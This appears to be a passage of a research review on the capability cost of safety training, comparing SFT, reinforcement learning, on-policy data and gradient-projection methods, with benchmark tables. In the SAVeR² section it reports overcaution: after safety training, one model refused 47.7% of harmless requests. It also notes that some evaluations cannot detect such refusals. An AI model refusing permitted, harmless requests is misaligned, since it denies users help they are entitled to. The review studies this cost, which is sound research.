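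To find out why, the researchers built a task small enough to repeat hundreds of times. In ParityMNIST, a small network sees a handwritten digit and must answer with any even digit if the image shows an even one, or any odd digit if it shows an odd one. For an image of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. The researchers first trained the network on this task and on recognising items of clothing, using 500 images of each. They then trained it on the digit task alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing.

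A network can reach perfect accuracy on this task in many ways, some of which move it further from its starting point than others. Suppose that, given an image of a 4, it assigns each even digit a probability of 0.16 and each odd digit 0.04. It could become accurate by raising the probability of every even digit to 0.20, for a KL divergence of log(0.20/0.16), or 0.22. It could also learn to answer "0" every time, for a divergence of log(1/0.16), or 1.83. One of the SFT datasets taught the second solution by labelling every even image 0 and every odd image 1. Reinforcement learning rewarded any digit of the correct parity, so it did not favor 0 over the other even digits.

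In another experiment, the SFT labels for each image were drawn from the fully accurate set of probabilities closest to the network's original ones. SFT on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on answers from a network already trained with reinforcement learning did about as well as reinforcement learning. This is strong evidence that the choice of answers caused the forgetting, because the images and the SFT method stayed the same.

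The R² of 0.96 that Lambert reports between KL divergence and forgetting comes from this small network. In the language models, the R² was 0.71. Both figures use KL divergence averaged over the old model's outputs. Averaging over the new model's outputs, as in the example, gave an R² of 0.93 on the digit task. The size of the weight change predicted forgetting much less well, with an R² between 0.34 and 0.58 depending on the measure.

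This supports distribution shift as a cause but doesn't rule out competition in the weights. In the digit experiment, the training steps that raised the divergence most also tended to move the weights in the direction that worsened clothing recognition, so the two causes may overlap. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why a larger divergence disrupts old abilities, but they list limited capacity as one possibility.

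The chemistry SFT was also repeated on Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The larger models started with better general abilities, but lost about as much general ability for each gain in chemistry as the smaller models did.

### Answers the model has just written

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found the same advantage for reinforcement learning in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights. They taught each model to follow instructions, answer MMLU questions or solve Countdown puzzles, in which the solver writes an arithmetic expression that equals a target number. SFT used correct answers from a 70-billion-weight Llama model. The table gives the gain on the new task and the average loss on other tasks in percentage points, where a negative loss is an improvement.

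| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | RL gain | RL loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

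These results are surprising at first, because reinforcement learning might seem more likely than SFT to make a model lose old behaviour. SFT pushes a model to cover every answer in its training data, while reinforcement learning lets it concentrate on a few answers that score well.

#### Two peaks on a line

Chen and colleagues explain the result with a model whose outputs are points on a line. Good answers to old tasks cluster around −3 and good answers to the new task around 3.5. The model starts with two peaks of probability, a large one near −3.5 for the old tasks and a small one at 0.5 for the new task. Training has to move the small peak to 3.5 without disturbing the large one.

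In this example, SFT trains only on answers from around 3.5. It stretches the small peak towards them and takes probability from the large peak, because the total must remain 1. Reinforcement learning trains on samples from both of the model's peaks, which include old answers that are already good. It moves the small peak towards the new answers and leaves the large one almost intact. When the model had learned the new answers about equally well under both methods, SFT had lost 0.12 of the model's overlap with the old answers.

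Reinforcement learning's advantage depends on where the model starts. If the model has only one peak, both methods must move it, and reinforcement learning causes slightly more forgetting (0.70 of the overlap, versus 0.64). Even with two peaks, reinforcement learning begins to cause forgetting when the new answers are far enough away. For safety training, this suggests that reinforcement learning should do least harm in a model that already refuses some harmful requests, because it can make an existing behaviour more common.

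#### How recent the answers have to be

Chen and colleagues also tested which part of reinforcement learning protects a model's old abilities. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions. A simpler algorithm that doesn't compare answers within a group also caused little forgetting in most tests. Shenfeld and colleagues found that training a model only on its own current correct answers protected old abilities about as well as training that also penalised its wrong answers. All of these methods used on-policy data, meaning answers the model generated during training.

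Training a model on answers it wrote only once, before training began, did not prevent forgetting. Llama-3.2-1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks after training on its own earlier answers to MMLU questions, and 28.9 after training on the larger model's answers. When Qwen models wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, they matched or beat the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting. This method takes less compute than reinforcement learning, which needs new answers at every step.

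The result for old answers seems to conflict with *ThinkSafe*, where Qwen3-1.7B lost only half a point after training on responses it had written beforehand. *ThinkSafe* used LoRA, whereas Chen and colleagues trained their smallest models at a high learning rate. A lower rate reduced the forgetting but left the models worse at the new task. Training on a model's own earlier responses may therefore offer little protection when the training is aggressive enough.

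Chen and colleagues also found a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52 over all their models, methods and tasks. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 14.0 points at a divergence of only 3.0 after SFT on its own MMLU answers, whereas it lost 0.9 points at a divergence of 34.9 after reinforcement learning on Countdown. Divergence is summed over tokens, so tasks with long answers may produce larger totals. Each estimate also used only 100 examples. Within each task, reinforcement learning had the smallest divergence and the smallest loss. The measure seems useful for comparing training runs on one task, but not across tasks.

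#### Forgotten or only unused

Some of the losses look too large to be explained by erased knowledge. After SFT on 10,000 Countdown arithmetic puzzles, Llama-3.1-8B's win rate against GPT-4 in a conversation test fell from 41.6% to zero. The training is unlikely to have removed the model's ability to converse, and the model may have begun to respond to every message as if it were a puzzle. Nobody tried to recover the ability with a different prompt.

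Shenfeld and colleagues looked for changes inside the models, beyond their answers, by comparing how they represent paragraphs from Wikipedia. A model trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.94 for similarity to the original model and one trained with SFT scored 0.56, where 1 means the paragraphs are arranged in the same way. SFT had evidently changed more than the format of the answers, but a rearranged representation can still contain the same knowledge.

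*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (May 2026) found a similar benefit from on-policy data, which comes from the model's current responses, compared with fixed responses. After training to resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), the fixed-response version of gpt-oss-20b scored below 10% on science questions, mathematics and instruction following. The on-policy version kept much more of its ability. In another test, Qwen3-4B had no measurable loss with either method, so fixed responses do not always reduce capability.

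### Filtering each update

While on-policy training changes the answers a model learns from, null-space projection limits how each safety example can change the weights. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) combined this projection with reinforcement learning in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*.

A layer of the network multiplies its input k by a weight matrix W. If training adds an update Δ to the weights, the layer's output becomes

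(W + Δ)k = Wk + Δk.

The output for an input k stays the same if Δk = 0, so the method removes the part of Δ that would change the output for general-task inputs.

Suppose a layer has two inputs, one output and the weights (2, 5). Inputs from general tasks are all multiples of (1, 1), and a harmful request produces the input (3, 1). This layer's update from a single example points along that example's input, so the safety update might also be (3, 1). The filter splits this update into (2, 2), which lies along the general inputs, and (1, −1), which is perpendicular to them, and keeps only (1, −1).

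| Update | New weights | Output for general input (1, 1) | Output for harmful input (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 5) | 7 | 11 |
| Unfiltered, (3, 1) | (5, 6) | 11 | 21 |
| Filtered, (1, −1) | (3, 4) | 7 | 13 |

The filtered update still moves the harmful output in the intended direction, but by 2 instead of 10. Further training steps can make up the difference. If the harmful input had also been a multiple of (1, 1), the filter would have removed the whole update, and the layer could not have learned from that input.

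In a real layer, the general inputs point in many directions. Niu and colleagues collect these inputs from 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, mathematics and code, and store them as the columns of a matrix K. The eigenvectors of KKᵀ are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue measures how strongly the general inputs point along its direction. They keep the directions with eigenvalues below 0.0005 as the columns of a matrix U, and multiply each safety gradient by UUᵀ. In the two-dimensional example, U contains the single direction (1, −1)/√2, and multiplying (3, 1) by UUᵀ gives (1, −1).

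The protection is approximate, because the eigenvalues are small rather than zero. It also covers only the kinds of input in the sample.

#### Results on two models

Niu and colleagues tested the method on Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with about 11,000 safety prompts. A separate safety model supplied the reward. SORRY-Bench and HarmBench measure how often a model gives harmful answers, and AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's responses to those of a reference model. The table compares the method with DPO on safety preferences, with all figures in percentages.

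| Model | SORRY-Bench (harmful) | HarmBench (harmful) | GSM8K | MMLU | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 34.2 | 7.5 | 75.4 | 63.8 | 96.2 |
| Llama, DPO | 14.8 | 5.7 | 62.6 | 57.8 | 93.6 |
| Llama, null-space | 16.8 | 0.2 | 76.4 | 63.6 | 93.2 |
| Qwen, original | 41.9 | 13.8 | 81.7 | 71.7 | 94.4 |
| Qwen, DPO | 40.9 | 18.3 | 80.7 | 71.4 | 94.5 |
| Qwen, null-space | 19.5 | 0.5 | 82.0 | 71.7 | 94.3 |

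On Llama, null-space projection avoided the 13-point loss in school mathematics that DPO caused. Qwen lost little ability with DPO, but its safety hardly improved either. With null-space projection, Llama lost an average of about 0.6 points across seven general tests, and Qwen gained about 0.2. None of the tests counts refusals of harmless requests, so a model could become overcautious without its scores falling.

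DPO differs from null-space projection in more than the filter, so a fairer comparison is with the same reinforcement learning algorithm without the filter. When run without a KL penalty, that algorithm made the models safe but significantly lowered their general scores. Adding the penalty preserved their abilities but left them much less safe. Reinforcement learning alone was therefore not enough here, in contrast to the results of Shenfeld and Chen, possibly because the reward covered only safety and did not penalize losses in usefulness.

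These results are good evidence for conflict in the weights. Niu and colleagues report that the filtered models' weights moved further than the unfiltered models' did, which counts against the simpler explanation that filtering makes every update smaller. This is only weak support, because they judged the movement from a type of plot that can distort distances. The conflict is clearer when the number of general examples taken into account rises from 500 to 2,000. This preserved more ability but left the model less safe, because protecting more directions leaves fewer for learning to refuse.

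#### A few protected directions

Orthogonal gradient projection, published in February 2026, protects much less. Sun and colleagues measure a model's error on a few small sets of general examples and calculate the gradient of each error. With about 200 examples each of helpful and truthful answers, this gives two directions. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors spanning those directions, the method changes each safety gradient g to

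g − U(Uᵀg).

This keeps the errors on the reference sets steady to a first approximation, but individual outputs can change. The directions shift as the model learns, so Sun and colleagues recalculate them every 5 steps in DPO and every 30 in SFT.

The table shows scores before safety training, after ordinary SFT and DPO, and after the same two stages with projection. StrongREJECT and WildChat measure safe responses, IFEval measures instruction following, and SimpleQA measures knowledge of obscure facts.

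| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 44.8 / 95.5 / 97.1 | 56.6 / 99.9 / 94.5 |
| WildChat | 16.0 / 65.8 / 63.6 | 15.8 / 59.4 / 45.8 |
| IFEval | 64.3 / 51.9 / 64.0 | 67.3 / 43.3 / 57.7 |
| SimpleQA | 3.3 / 0.5 / 3.0 | 1.9 / 0.3 / 3.3 |
| MMLU | 73.5 / 72.1 / 70.6 | 71.1 / 69.0 / 70.0 |

Projection prevented nearly all of Qwen's loss in instruction following and more than half of Llama's. On Llama, this came with a large loss of safety on WildChat. Qwen scored lower on MMLU with projection than without it.

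Sun and colleagues' average gain for Qwen makes the benefit look broader than it was. The average uses percentage changes relative to each original score, so a small change in the SimpleQA score has a large effect. The rise from 0.53% to 3.03% on that test accounts for about 7.5 of the 8.8 points that projection added to the average. The rise might not reflect a difference in knowledge, because a model that had learned to decline uncertain questions would also score lower on SimpleQA.

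In other tests, Sun and colleagues applied DPO to Qwen and used projection to protect one direction at a time. SimpleQA recovered from 1.57% to 3.17% when they protected only the truthful direction, but only to 1.94% when they protected only the helpful direction. In both cases, safety on StrongREJECT also rose from 63.6% to more than 70%. These results suggest that projection does more than weaken the updates, since that alone should have reduced the gain in safety and made the choice of direction matter less.

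Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that LoRA worked well for reasoning models but not for a small instruction-tuned one. The model's small size may have contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Sun and colleagues' experiments included instruction-tuned models with 7 and 8 billion weights, and LoRA scored lower than ordinary training on IFEval in five of six comparisons. After SFT and DPO, Qwen fell to 29.4% with LoRA, compared with 51.9% without it.

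Projection recovered most or all of the IFEval performance lost during SFT on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. It took 2 hours 56 minutes, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes for plain SFT and just over 4 hours for SFT with 10,000 general examples mixed in.

### Safety rewards and problems of the right difficulty

*SAVeR²* combines several remedies for reasoning models. After a brief SFT stage with 100 safety examples, the model trains with reinforcement learning on harmful requests, mathematics, programming and general questions. A program or a model checks the answers to all but the harmful requests. For those, GPT-4o grades whether the model identified the danger in its reasoning, avoided harmful content, gave an answer consistent with its reasoning and offered something useful. Written guidelines for each prompt make these grades more specific, but a language model's judgment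 is still less certain than a check of a mathematical answer.

The researchers choose prompts that are moderately difficult for each model. The training algorithm compares several responses to the same prompt, so the model learns nothing from a prompt if all its responses earn the same reward. If each response either passes or fails, four responses all get the same result about 81% of the time when the chance of passing is 95%, but only 12.5% of the time when it is 50%. In the researchers' tests, training stabilized on the selected prompts but not on randomly chosen ones.

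*SAVeR²* also filters the safety gradient, but only when it conflicts with the reasoning gradient. If the two gradients are g_s and g_r, and their product g_s·g_r is negative, the method replaces g_s with

g_s − (g_s·g_r / |g_r|²) g_r.

Suppose the reasoning gradient is (1, 1). A safety gradient of (1, −3) has a dot product of −2 with it, so the filter changes the safety gradient to (2, −2), which to a first approximation no longer affects reasoning. A safety gradient of (3, 1) would improve both abilities, so *SAVeR²* leaves it unchanged. Orthogonal projection would reduce it to (1, −1), removing the part that helps reasoning.

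The table gives average scores before and after training for three DeepSeek-R1-Distill models. The general tests cover mathematics, programming and knowledge.

| Model | Safety | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 31.0 → 82.7 | 45.9 → 47.4 |
| 7 billion | 44.0 → 92.8 | 65.5 → 64.8 |
| 14 billion | 65.8 → 94.3 | 73.4 → 73.8 |

The averages don't show that the 7-billion-weight model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. The researchers also trained the full 671-billion-weight DeepSeek-R1. Its MMLU score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%, a small loss for a model that size, but they published no mathematics or programming scores for it alongside this result.

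The gradient filter's contribution is unclear. Without it, the 7-billion-weight model's Math-500 score fell from 93.1% to 90.6%. Removing the ordinary reasoning problems had the same effect, but so did removing the reward for avoiding harmful content, which should have little to do with mathematics. Differences of this size may therefore be due to chance.

#### The cost in false refusals

Training hurt the 7-billion-parameter model's willingness to answer harmless requests more than it hurt its reasoning. Its false refusal rate, averaged over three sets of harmless requests, rose from 4.7% to 47.7%. Adding harmless requests to the training and rewarding the model for answering them reduced the rate to 22.3%, but also lowered average safety by about three points.

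The safety scores in the main comparison match those of the version that refused 47.7% of these harmless requests, so the main results seem to describe that version. Protecting the reasoning gradient preserves a model's ability to solve problems, but it doesn't teach the model which requests it should refuse.

### When reasoning training does the damage

Narrow training for purposes other than safety can also lower scores on other tasks. In *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads both images and text, with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems alone. The model got better at reasoning but worse at LISA, a test of locating objects in images from a description.

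They then mixed in general data, including examples of locating objects and reading text in images. Their own method, RECAP, also adjusts the weight of each training objective according to how its loss has been changing. The table shows accuracy on LISA, on MathVerse (mathematics with diagrams) and on VizWiz (questions about photographs taken by blind people).

| Training | LISA | MathVerse | VizWiz |
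|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 26.3 | 50.8 |
| Reasoning only | 57.6 | 40.7 | 62.5 |
| With general data, equal weights | 65.2 | 36.1 | 54.1 |
| The same, plus a KL penalty | 65.1 | 34.0 | 53.1 |
| RECAP | 67.2 | 40.8 | 62.0 |

Adding general data prevented the loss on LISA, and adding a KL penalty as well did not help further. Similarly, in InstructGPT, mixing in pretraining text preserved existing abilities better than a stronger KL penalty did. Part of the benefit on LISA may come from direct practice, since the added data included a task much like the one in LISA.

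RECAP also kept the gain in reasoning, but why it did so is less clear. It gives each objective a priority s and sets its weight in proportion to exp(s/5). Late in training, the priorities differed by about 0.3, so the weights differed by only about 6%. Larger differences early in training, or chance, may explain much of its advantage over equal weights.

The damage from reasoning training was also narrow. Scores fell on only two of nine tests, LISA and a test of reading text in images, and the drop on the second was less than a point. Some of the study's other low scores look like grading failures. Vision-R1-7B, another group's reasoning model, scored zero on a set of diagram questions where the original Qwen model scored 67.6%. Random answers to multiple-choice questions would earn some credit, so the grader probably failed to parse the model's answers.

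The decline on LISA is an exception to the finding that reinforcement learning causes little forgetting. The model may have moved too far from tasks that need no reasoning, or it may have learned to reason at length where a direct answer works better. Phan and colleagues found some support for the second explanation when they rewarded a model for thinking on an object-location task and its thinking still shrank from several hundred characters to a few dozen or less. They did not test whether asking the reasoning-only model for an immediate answer would restore its score.

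In Chen and colleagues' experiments, ordinary SFT on arithmetic puzzles or knowledge questions also caused large losses on other tests, including safety tests. A study that finds a loss after refusal training therefore needs a control with the same amount of training on another narrow task. Otherwise, it can't show whether the safety content or the narrowness of the training caused the loss.

### Safety before the final stage

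Most of these experiments add a short stage of safety training to a finished model, when it has the most capability to lose, and train it on only a narrow range of text. Developers could instead address safety earlier in training.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) tested adding safety data at different points in pretraining. Losses on standard benchmarks were minimal, scores sometimes rose slightly, and results were slightly better on average when the data came earlier. Models that received the data from the start, or a fifth of the way through, also complied with slightly more harmless requests under ordinary sampling. The researchers attribute the gains to high-quality synthetic text, so data quality may explain them as well as timing.

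Removing data can also help. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) used gradients to find and remove ordinary training examples that made models less safe. Models from three families then resisted an automated jailbreak attack better than models trained on the full dataset, and usually performed similarly in mathematics, programming and knowledge. Because this approach needs no extra refusal examples, it avoids teaching a model a fixed phrase or an unfamiliar way of reasoning, but it can't teach a model to handle dangers that the remaining data doesn't cover.

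### Few comparisons from the companies

Apart from the full DeepSeek-R1, the language models in the main experiments here had at most 20 billion weights, and most had 14 billion or fewer. Nearly all were open models that other groups had already trained. A company training its own model usually uses many more stages and can mix safety examples with the rest of the training data. A remedy that works on 11,000 safety prompts might be unnecessary or too weak in that process.

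The most useful evidence would be a pair of production models that differ only in whether they had safety training, but companies rarely release such a pair. The two matched OpenAI models that Yuan and colleagues trained come close, but both had safety training. In the same study, reviewers rated 90% of responses from GPT-5's reasoning model safe, compared with 85% of o3's, and found GPT-5 more helpful 56% of the time. But GPT-5 was also a newer model, and the test covered safety-related prompts rather than general ability.

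Nori and colleagues found that GPT-4 had a small loss on medical exams. OpenAI's own exam scores for the model were almost the same before and after post-training, but they reflect all of the post-training, so gains from learning to follow instructions could have hidden a loss from safety training.

In the closest recent comparison, a 2026 experiment, a model trained partly on alignment-focused data did no worse on hard science questions. One experiment can't establish that safety training doesn't reduce capabilities in production models.
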